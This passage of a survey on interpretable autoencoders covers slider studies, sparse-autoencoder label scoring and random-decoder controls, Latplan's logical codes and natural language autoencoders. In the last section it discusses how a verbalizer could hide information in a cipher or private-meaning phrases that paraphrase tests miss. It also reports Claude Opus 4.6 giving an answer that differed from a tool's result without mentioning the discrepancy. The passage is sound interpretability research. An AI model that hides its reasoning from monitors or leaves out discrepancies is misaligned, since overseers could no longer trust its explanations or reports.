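Participants' comments about the sliders are better evidence. Ross and colleagues had ten students think aloud while working with MNIST and type in names for the sliders. Most left the plain autoencoder's sliders unnamed. For one slider of the β-TCVAE with labels, students wrote "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and similar names. In a smaller trial with dSprites, a participant found it confusing that two of the VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally. This evidence comes from one person, and the diagonal was curved, but it suggests that people may find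 "right" and "up" easier to use than mixtures of the two, even where the mixtures also describe a position completely.

The students also understood less as the number of sliders grew. Their agreement that they understood many of the sliders was 3.6 out of 5 for the best model with five sliders, and 2.4 with ten. Ross and colleagues suspect that a code with 100 entries would overwhelm people's working memory unless only a few entries mattered at a time.

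### What a latent traversal can hide

Researchers more often present a feature as a latent traversal, printed as a row of outputs. Ross and colleagues tested whether people learn anything from these. Participants saw one output and judged whether one entry of its code was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either traversals or groups of examples with low, medium and high values of that entry.

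This task did not separate good codes from bad ones. With grouped examples from dSprites, participants were right 75% of the time for the true factors and 61% for the plain autoencoder. On Sinelines the order was reversed, with 65% for the true factors and 81% for the plain autoencoder. None of the differences met the strict threshold. Participants could look for the example that most resembled the output in question, without needing to understand the feature.

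The Sinelines formula explains some of the failures with the true factors. Adding 2π to the phase z₅ leaves the wave unchanged, so the lowest and highest phases give the same series, and nobody can tell them apart. Rotation in dSprites has the same problem. Frequency is harder to see for a different reason. A small increase in z₄ changes x_t at the rate

z₃t cos(z₄t + z₅),

which is proportional to the amplitude z₃. About one series in ten has an amplitude below 0.1, a tenth of the typical spread of the intercept. A traversal of the frequency that starts from such a series shows a row of nearly straight lines, and a reader would conclude that the entry does nothing.

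The same dependence on the starting point can make a feature look simpler than it is. Four students gave one of the β-TCVAE's sliders four different names: "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0". They may well have started from different digits. A traversal from a single digit would have supported only one of those names, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

The layout of a traversal can also mislead people. Participants read vertical position almost perfectly from traversals of dSprites but struggled with horizontal position, because the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures. A slider instead changes the picture in place and lets a person start from as many different codes as they like.

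### Scoring a label automatically

A sparse autoencoder can have too many features for a person to try one by one. At one minute each, 73,728 features would take about 154 eight-hour days. Researchers therefore use language models to interpret the features, an approach that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 by having GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a typical version of this test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They show GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and prompt it for a short description. They then give the description to a second copy of the model, along with 100 other texts. Half of these activate the feature, at various strengths, and the other half are random texts that don't. The second copy classifies each text as activating the feature or not, and the score is the share it gets right,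 so guessing would give about 0.5.

The random texts make the test easy for labels that are too broad, like "stop" in Gao and colleagues' example. Suppose a feature responds only to "red" but is labelled "colours". If 5 of the 50 random texts mention some other colour, the label scores 0.95. If all 50 mentioned other colours, it would score 0.50.

A high score can also overstate how well a label predicts when a feature is active, because most features are rare. Suppose a feature is active in one text out of 1,000, and its label is right for 90% of the texts where the feature is active and 90% of those where it is inactive. Someone using the label on 1,000 ordinary texts would probably identify the one where the feature is active, but would also wrongly pick out about 100 others. About 99% of their positive predictions would be wrong.

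*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests how often a feature activates on newly generated texts that resemble the ones that activate it. Most features do well. But of 1,347 features with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Spot checks confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. The labels of these 82 features therefore predict their behaviour poorly, despite the high scores.

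### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

All these labels describe only when a feature is active. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compare labels based on activating texts with two kinds based on output tokens in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). For the first kind, they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the language model's final activations into token scores, and take the highest-scoring tokens. For the second, they amplify the feature and record which tokens become more likely. A language model then turns each list of tokens into a description.

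The researchers then test each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first five activate it more on average. In the output test, the researchers generate texts while amplifying the feature, and again while amplifying each of two random features. A judging model then picks the set that fits the label, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

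Labels from inputs did better on the input test, and labels from outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining them gave the best overall results, but success on the output test was still modest, reaching about 66% for features of the main stream of activations and only 45% to 50% for features of the MLP layers.

The researchers also read pairs of labels for 100 features themselves:

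| Relation between the input label and the output label | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that together give a fuller description | 23% |
| Output label more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They considered only labels that had passed both tests, so the two kinds of label probably differ more often across all features. In Liu and colleagues' stricter comparison, 70.7% of label pairs weren't equivalent, and that comparison also covered only features with reliable labels.

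A feature can be readable even when its input and output labels differ. One feature in the study is active in sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it promotes words about war. Together, the labels suggest that the feature contributes "war" when the text is about business competition, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A reader can learn this conditional rule, but someone who knew only the input label would amplify the feature to get a text about business and get one about war instead.

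Output labels can also describe dead features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these labels to build new inputs, which activated 62% of the dead features in the main stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. But in 73% of the successful cases, the input that worked was a single token after the marker that opens a text, so these features may have little to do with ordinary language.

### Choosing features for their effects

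Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the same difference with numbers instead of descriptions. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and look at the listed token that ends up ranked highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, they compute

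(1 − r/|V|) · p

with and without amplification. The output score is the difference.

In a sample of 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Very few features scored high on both. About 60% of all features had an output score below 0.01, so amplifying them barely promoted the words that seemed to define them.

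A user who chooses features by what activates them can pick the wrong one for controlling the model's output. For example, a feature in layer 8 of the 2B model responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately has no noticeable effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the last word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0, but amplifying it produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

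Even the few features that score high on both measures behave oddly. Amplifying a feature whose top word is "contact" produces "lenses" over and over, and amplifying one for "mission" produces "statement". These features seem to promote the word that usually follows their top word.

The output score relies on one prompt and 20 words, so a feature for sarcasm or long sentences would score close to zero however well it worked. It is therefore safer to say that 60% of the features don't stand for particular words than that they have no readable effect.

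Selecting features by output score helps with steering, which means pushing a model's text towards a concept. On AxBench, a set of steering tests, Arad and colleagues report scores two to three times higher than earlier ones for sparse autoencoders. Part of this gain comes from their set-up rather than the filtering, since their unfiltered features already scored 0.29 in layer 20 and 0.39 in layer 31, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 in the earlier work. Filtering raised their scores to 0.55 and 0.47, but those averages leave out the concepts whose features failed the filter. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.08 and 1.07, so plain English is still a better way to request a concept than these features.

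*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour aren't the best for producing it. Several features that point in nearly the same direction as a trained classifier for the behaviour can work about equally well. A concept may therefore correspond to several features rather than just one.

### True features that good scores miss

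Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a good label for a feature is a sign that training has found something real in the network. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew.

They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and average number of active features. They counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

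In one version of the data, all features were equally common. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks. All four autoencoders explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

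The version with equally common features is stronger evidence against the autoencoder, although the figures from the other version sound more realistic. In that other version, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An autoencoder that finds only those features has still found most of what the data contain, and the rarest features occur about three times in a million data points. When all features are equally common, differences in frequency can't explain why the autoencoder misses so many. The three features it found account for about 0.1% of the activations, so it must have rebuilt the data from other directions.

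A long list of features can reconstruct a vector well even if the features are random. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a similarity of about 0.34 with it, and subtracting the right amount of that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Twenty such steps, each using the best direction for what is left, would remove more than 80% by a rough estimate. Good reconstruction from 20 active features is therefore weak evidence that they are the true ones.

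### Controls that are partly random

For real networks, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. They used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries of 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time. There were three controls:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that features add stay at their random starting values.
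- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when features activate stay random.

Everything else in each control trains as usual. If the standard tests detect what training has learned, the controls should do much worse.

One test is the automated label score. Another, sparse probing, resembles Gao and colleagues' 61 classification tasks and measures how often a classifier is right when it uses only the best single feature. The editing test changes features to alter one fact and leave others alone. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

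The controls nearly match the trained autoencoder in the paper's headline comparison, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The controls' scores for labels and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and their score for probing comes from the frozen decoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
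|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37°, which is a lot in a space this large. If d₀ is the random start, training can reach

d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6u,

where u is any direction at right angles to d₀. The learned part u has a similarity of 0.6 with the result. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any of the directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the control works through vanishingly small adjustments. Their calculation rules out pointing exactly at the feature. It doesn't rule out pointing partly at it, with thirty times the similarity that chance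 would give.

At one of the tighter limits tested, a similarity of 0.95 (18°), the probing score was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. This weakens the objection, but the learned part still has a similarity of 0.31 with the result.

When the decoder is frozen, the encoder still trains freely. Label scores and probing depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Good results on those two tests therefore show that a trained encoder can find readable patterns even when the decoder's directions are random. The random directions also carry some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to vary in the same way as real activations, which worked better than drawing them uniformly.

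Editing does depend on the decoder, and the frozen decoder scores much lower than the trained one. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact but would always preserve the others. One control on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485 for editing. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, so its gain over 0.5 is about a quarter of the trained autoencoder's. The editing results for Llama-3-8B and for a later layer of Gemma are nearly uninformative, because even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

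The frozen encoder is the fairest control for readability because its features activate according to random directions. Only about 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder's features averaged 0.90, so training makes features more readable. But the frozen encoder also scored 0.64 in probing, where chance is 0.5. Random directions therefore achieve over 60% of the trained autoencoder's gain over chance, which makes finding a "sentiment feature" among 73,728 by probing weaker evidence than it looks.

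Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, but a score means little without a control run on the same test.

### How much of a score is noise

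Small gaps between scores may also be due to noise in the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed of the test. From the spread, he calculated that a difference between two single scores is unlikely to be chance if it is at least 0.016 for automated labels, 0.035 for probing with one feature, or 0.004 for editing.

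By this standard, the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 for labels is small but probably real. The difference between 0.69 and 0.72 for probing could be noise if each figure came from a single run. For editing, training adds much more noise than the test does. The scores in Korznikov and colleagues' table vary by 0.04 to 0.05 between training runs, so 0.73 and 0.72 are indistinguishable.

Because a precise test can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features and checked whether the scores rose with true quality. Probing scores did so reasonably well. For the features that the autoencoders could be expected to learn, the scores' correlation with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of features used. But with 16 features per task, probing stopped distinguishing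 good autoencoders from better ones on the simplest tasks. Nearly all of them scored above 0.99, although the average similarity between their learned directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Another common test removes the features tied to a misleading cue and measures whether a biased classifier improves. A perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on this test. On real activations, scores sometimes fell as training went on. Chanin recommends abandoning this test and a related one that had similar problems.

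He couldn't check automated labels or fact editing against the truth, because artificial features have no meaning to describe and no facts to edit. So although the score that most directly concerns readability is steady from one run to the next, its steadiness alone doesn't show that a high score means people can read the feature.

These tests are hard to use for improving autoencoders because many of them can't reliably distinguish similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including probing with one feature, the best variant was different for each seed.

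### Features that drop out when the wording changes

A readable feature should also stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2. They paraphrased texts in which a feature was active and measured how often it stayed active.

Common features, active in at least half of all cases, almost always survived. Rare ones, active in 0.5% to 5% of cases, often didn't, and they fared worse the more features the autoencoder could use at once:

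| Features allowed at once | Rare features that survive a paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

Quadrupling the list from 3,072 to 12,288 features changed the average survival rate by less than two percentage points.

The TopK rule is the main cause. Suppose it keeps the top two features, and three features score 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49. A paraphrase that lowers the second score by 0.02 switches that feature off and the third one on, although the evidence for each has barely changed. Allowing more features moves the cut-off down to where many scores are close together. Huang and colleagues found that features nearest the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, while those farthest above it dropped out 0.6% of the time.

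Meanwhile, reconstruction improved, with squared error in the largest dictionary falling from 1.35 with 32 active features to 0.89 with 128. The autoencoder that reconstructs best therefore has the least dependable rare features. This is a problem for the argument for long dictionaries, because the extra entries are supposed to provide rare and specific features.

Huang and colleagues reduced this loss by adding a training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors in the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points, with little change in the quality of the copies. They also point out that some rare features may track exact wording or syntax. A feature for the word "purchase" should switch off when the paraphrase uses "buy". The ideal survival rate for a whole dictionary is therefore below 100%, but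 nobody can say how far below without knowing what each feature means.

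## Autoencoders whose code is made of words or logical symbols

Researchers usually label latent features after training, and then have to check whether the labels fit. A designer can instead choose a readable form for the code before training, such as a list of true-or-false statements or a paragraph of English, though training still determines what the statements or sentences stand for.

### Symbols for a planner

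A planner is a program that searches for a series of actions leading from one state of the world to another. It needs a list of propositions, each true or false in a given state, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. People usually write both lists by hand. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced Latplan, which learns both lists from unlabelled pairs of pictures that show a puzzle before and after a move. The user supplies one picture of the starting position and one of the goal. The encoder turns both into propositions, the planner finds a path between them, and the decoder turns each step into a picture.

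The encoder and decoder form a VAE with binary entries. As Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in the journal version of *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, explain, the encoder computes a number l for each entry, adds random noise and outputs

z = 1/(1 + e^(−(l + noise)/τ)).

The temperature τ falls during training, which pushes each entry of the code toward 0 or 1. For example, if l + noise is 0.5, z is 0.62 at τ = 1 but 0.99 at τ = 0.1. The decoder learns to draw pictures from these nearly binary values, and each entry then serves as a proposition, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If a move changes a two-entry code from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the corresponding action requires z₁ false and z₂ true, and it makes z₁ true and z₂ false.

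A person can follow this logic without knowing what the propositions mean. In one learned model with 200 propositions, for example, an action requires z₁₆ to be false and z₃₆ to be true, among other conditions, and makes z₆₀ true and z₈₇ false. Asai and colleagues write that such states are "not interpretable for a human observer", so Latplan shows its plans as pictures.

A planner works better with some codes than with others. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles that slide around a three-by-three frame with one gap. A person might describe a position with 81 propositions of the form "tile 5 is in cell 2", counting the gap as a ninth tile. Sliding can reach only 181,440 positions, so 18 propositions are enough to tell them apart. But the longer list allows actions that apply in many positions. "Slide tile 5 from cell 2 to cell 3" changes four propositions and works wherever the other seven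 tiles are, and 192 such actions cover the whole puzzle. If an 18-proposition code numbers the positions in random order, the planner may need a separate action for each of the 483,840 possible moves.

Later versions of Latplan train the code and the action model together, which favours codes whose actions have fixed effects. Suppose a move makes p true whatever q is. If the code replaces q with r, which is true when exactly one of p and q is true, the same move makes r true in some states and false in others, so the planner needs two actions to represent it instead of one. Training therefore somewhat favours p and q, but it doesn't favour propositions that people have names for. "Tile 5 is in cell 2" suits a planner because moves affect it simply, and a property with no name could suit it just as well.

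The symbols also have to be stable, but Asai and colleagues found that at first some propositions flipped at random between nearly identical pictures, because the encoder gave "true" and "false" about equal probability. If five propositions behave like this, two encodings of the same picture agree on all five only once in 32 tries on average, and the planner may fail to detect that it has reached its goal. The VAE's penalty probably contributes, since it pulls each proposition towards a prior in which true and false are equally likely, and an unused proposition matches that prior best by flipping at random.

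### Predicates over objects

A proposition such as z₃₆ has no parts, so a reader sees only its number and truth value. *Unsupervised Grounding of Plannable First-Order Logic Representation from Images* (Asai, 2019) replaces such propositions with predicates that apply to objects. A reader who sees that pred(monkey, banana) is true can guess that the predicate means something like "eating" or "holding", and further examples might show which.

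Asai's network receives a list of objects that another system has already found. Each unit selects a fixed number of these objects and applies a set of predicates to them. All units share the same predicates, so each predicate has to work for many combinations of objects. A unit selects each object entirely or not at all, so no predicate applies to a blend of a dog and a cat.

The code for an 8-puzzle position has 1,250 entries, one for each pairing of 25 units with 50 predicates. Each unit picks two objects. Asai interpreted the first five predicates by looking at pairs of tiles that made each one true or false. All five are easy to read, but only one expresses a relation between two objects. It is true when both tiles are in row 2 and the first is to the left of the second. The other four combine a separate condition on each tile, such as "the first is in the corner cell (0, 0) and the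 second is somewhere in row 1".

The decoder receives only the truth values, not the objects that each unit selected. A reader can therefore interpret the code of a given position as statements about particular tiles, but can't write new statements about chosen tiles and have the decoder build a position that matches them.

Asai also tested whether relations make the code shorter. For each number of objects per predicate, he looked for the network with the fewest weights that still copied positions well:

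| Code | Propositions | Weights in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates of one object | 90 | 287,343 |
| Predicates of two objects | 54 | 268,273 |
| Predicates of three objects | 63 | 303,302 |
| Latplan's original code | 18 | 3,404,467 |

Predicates that take two objects need fewer propositions than predicates that take one, which supports Asai's view that relations capture something general. Latplan's original code has the fewest propositions possible for the reachable positions, but its network has over 12 times as many weights. A shorter code can require a longer decoder, as description length would predict.

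With the new code, the planner solved all 40 of its 8-puzzle problems and all 30 problems with three blocks to stack. We can infer little about readability from these results, because Asai gave the planner a list of every possible move instead of general rules. They show that the code gives each state a distinct and stable description, but an unreadable code could do that equally well. The blocks had only 480 possible states, so nine propositions would have been enough, but the network used 1,000.

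Another option is to start with human predicates. Occhipinti, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Planning Representations That Are Grounded*, assume that the pictures come with descriptions in terms such as "left", "above" and "shape", and learn the rules of action from those. Readers can understand these terms at once, but Asai and colleagues adopt the word "parasitic" for systems that only learn to apply human symbols, because people have already decided how to divide up the world.

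### Logical queries about an anonymous code

One can also leave the code unchanged and learn how its entries relate to one another. In *Logical Interpretations of Autoencoders*, Fuxjaeger and Belle (2019) trained a VAE with a binary code on pictures, then fitted a probabilistic logic model to the codes and the picture labels. The model is a graph of "and" and "or" nodes with probabilities attached. It can efficiently compute, for example, the probability of the label "7" given that entry 3 is true and entry 8 is false. It can also sample a code given the label "7", and the decoder turns that code into a picture of a seven.

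With 32 binary entries, the model classified 89.55% of new MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.3% for an ordinary image classifier. Its accuracy was 75% on FashionMNIST and 29% on a collection with 47 kinds of letters and digits. Given two pictures, each of a zero or a one, it correctly determined whether exactly one showed a one 99.4% of the time. When the task was to add two digits from 0 to 9, it was right 9.92% of the time. Always answering "9" would do about as well, because 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9.

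The words in these queries are labels that people supplied. Fuxjaeger and Belle say that they don't infer the meanings of individual entries, but they do visualise the entries. For each one, they average many decoded pictures in which it is true and subtract the average of those in which it is false. On MNIST, the results included slightly bent lines and round shapes, which they take as a hint that the code is compositional. But entries that correlate with the one under study also differ between the two sets of pictures. If an entry is true mostly for zeros, the difference will look round even if the entry controls the thickness of the line. A latent traversal would avoid this problem.

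### Tying features to given words

The most direct way to name the entries in a code is to use the names in training. For a generative model with a concept bottleneck, people choose a list of concepts and label examples with them. Training then penalises the network when the entry for a concept differs from its label. Asai suggests teaching his network human symbols in a similar way.

The chosen concepts rarely determine the whole object. If people label only the width and height of the grey rectangles, the code also needs an unlabeled entry for brightness.

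Even a correctly labelled entry can contain something else. Suppose the entry for width holds

w + (b − 0.5)/10,

where b is the brightness, between 0.1 and 0.9. A rectangle 20 pixels wide with brightness 0.9 gets the value 20.04. The entry is never off by more than 0.04 pixels, so the penalty is tiny, but the decoder can round the number to find the width and read the brightness from the remainder. A person would read the width correctly and miss the rest. Restricting the entry to whole numbers would close this gap.

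Sparse autoencoders have too many features for people to label in advance, but a language model already contains a vector for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's embedding. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, use these vectors as anchors. For each feature direction dᵢ, they find the token embedding w with the highest cosine similarity, and then minimise

reconstruction error − λ · average over i of cos(dᵢ, w).

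The token becomes the feature's name. It can change during training, and λ sets how strongly the nearest token attracts the direction.

The constraint barely affected reconstruction. Explained variance was 0.965 with or without it on GPT-2 small, and 0.931 either way on the larger Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-2's first 11 layers, between 89% and 94% of the features had a similarity of at least 0.8 with their token, and in the last layer 68.5% did. Features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder mostly had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Llama needed a stronger constraint, and even then the alignment was high in the first layer, lower in the middle and poor in the last.

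Those percentages cover the whole dictionary, including any features that are never active. If a feature is never active, training can align it with a token without affecting reconstruction. Some features also share a name. In GPT-2, only 53% to 56% of the vocabulary served as names for aligned features, an average of about 1.7 features per name.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which the features are the token embeddings themselves. Its explained variance averaged −0.43 on GPT-2 and −0.02 on Llama, which is worse than always outputting the average activation. They conclude that the directions must be free to change, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the strict version also lacks the constant that the other autoencoders add to every reconstruction.

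For a sentence about a café on Baker Street, the active features of the GPT-2 autoencoder had names such as "located", "Street" and "corner". These looked sensible, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a name "is not a feature explanation". The anchor constrains only the direction that a feature adds. The encoder determines when the feature is active, and nothing ties the encoder to the token. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so a feature close to "Street" should directly make "Street" more likely, unless later layers counteract it. The name therefore works better as a label for the feature's output than as a description of the texts that activate it. This inference doesn't carry over to Llama, which uses separate vectors for input and output.

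### Activations described in English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses whole paragraphs as the code, which can describe much more than a single token can. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and they ran most of their experiments on Claude.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description z of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor is cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads the description and outputs a vector AR(z), and both copies train to reduce the average of

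‖h − AR(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from texts to vectors. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because words can't be adjusted in small steps. It samples descriptions, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely.

Before this joint training, the researchers trained the two copies separately. They prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize pieces of text by listing the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each text, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Explained variance after this stage was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain takes several times as much training.

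### What keeps the text readable

The reconstruction loss does not favor English over a cipher. Let π be any reversible scrambling of texts, such as replacing each word with a fixed substitute. If the verbalizer writes π(z) instead of z and the reconstructor undoes π before reading, the output is still AR(z) and the loss is the same. This is the text version of the rotated rectangle code. The length limit is also too loose to prevent a cipher in a small model. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 500 tokens can carry about 7,800 bits, more than the 5,376 bits that one of its activation vectors takes at 7 bits per number.

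The loss doesn't reward truth either. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about Korean royal history, whether or not the king appears in it. The reconstructor can learn that the phrase stands for Korean royal history, and its copy will be as accurate as one made from a true description.

Readability comes mainly from the initial training on summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that without it, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even though explained variance increased. Training on the summaries also passes on their assumptions. Opus 4.5 wrote them by guessing, from the texts alone, what a model might be processing, and the researchers concede that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings persisted throughout training.

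A KL penalty helps to preserve this start by limiting how far the verbalizer's texts can drift from a reference, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The same measure keeps a VAE's codes close to the prior. If the reference would write some garbled text once in a million tries and the verbalizer always writes it, the penalty is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. The penalty doesn't favour truth, because a fluent false sentence can be as probable under the reference as a fluent true one.

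To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes lowered explained variance only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the descriptions had relied on a code based on exact wording, the changes would have disrupted it. The test can't detect phrases that have acquired a private meaning, though, because "mentions King Jungjong" would still stand for Korean royal history when translated into French.

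Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences, or removing contradictory claims, lowered explained variance substantially. The researchers expected this, since both changes remove information. But the drop after removing contradictions implies that the contradictory claims improved the reconstruction, although they can't all be true.

### Editing a description

If a description works as a set of instructions, changing its words should change the model's behaviour in a corresponding way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally finished the couplet with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They then passed both versions through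 the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two vectors. Finally, they replaced the original activation h with

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the edit.

At α = 0.5 and above, the model no longer rhymed with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit preserved everything in h that the description left out, as edits that use sparse features also do.

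The researchers also replaced h entirely with the vector built from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This is a closer test of what the text can build by itself, and it had no effect on Opus 4.6's rhyme. The text may not have conveyed the plan, or the model may have stored its plan for "rabbit" in other layers or at other tokens. With the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse".

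Another weakness of the mouse edit is that inserting "mouse" into the description might simply make the model more likely to output that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers than adding a random vector did, even though the edit didn't insert the word "odd". But the tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

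### False claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the factual errors in these descriptions confabulations. For example, the couplet's descriptions quoted a line that wasn't in the prompt, about wearing a white jacket. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable claims about the input text from the descriptions and judge each one. They report false claims at a "substantial rate" that stayed roughly flat throughout training. Explained variance rose over the same period, so the reconstructions improved without the descriptions becoming more truthful.

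The descriptions' claims about a text's theme were true more often than their claims about names, quotations or other details, and most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes instead of relying on single claims.

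On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. This could be because a wrong detail can still indicate what kind of text the model was processing, as in the King Jungjong example. The differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims, and the judging model sometimes made mistakes.

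All these checks concern the input text, which anyone can compare with the description. Claims about what the model is planning or inferring would make the method most useful, but they are harder to check. The verbalizer is a full language model and could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Other methods can sometimes confirm a description. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance, and an analysis based on sparse features supported this.

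Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on sparse-autoencoder features for Neuronpedia, a website that hosts it in collaboration with Anthropic. When they gave the verbalizer feature directions instead of ordinary activations, it wrote passable descriptions for some of them. They also gave the reconstructor existing feature labels, but its outputs almost always matched the features' directions very poorly. They describe the experiments as unscientific and suspect a flaw in this comparison. A likely reason for the poor matches is that the reconstructor learned from long descriptions of whole activations, so it can't give a direction for each short phrase. Lin and Chanin also ask other researchers for reliable tests of these autoencoders that are hard to game.

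### Giving up the fixed list

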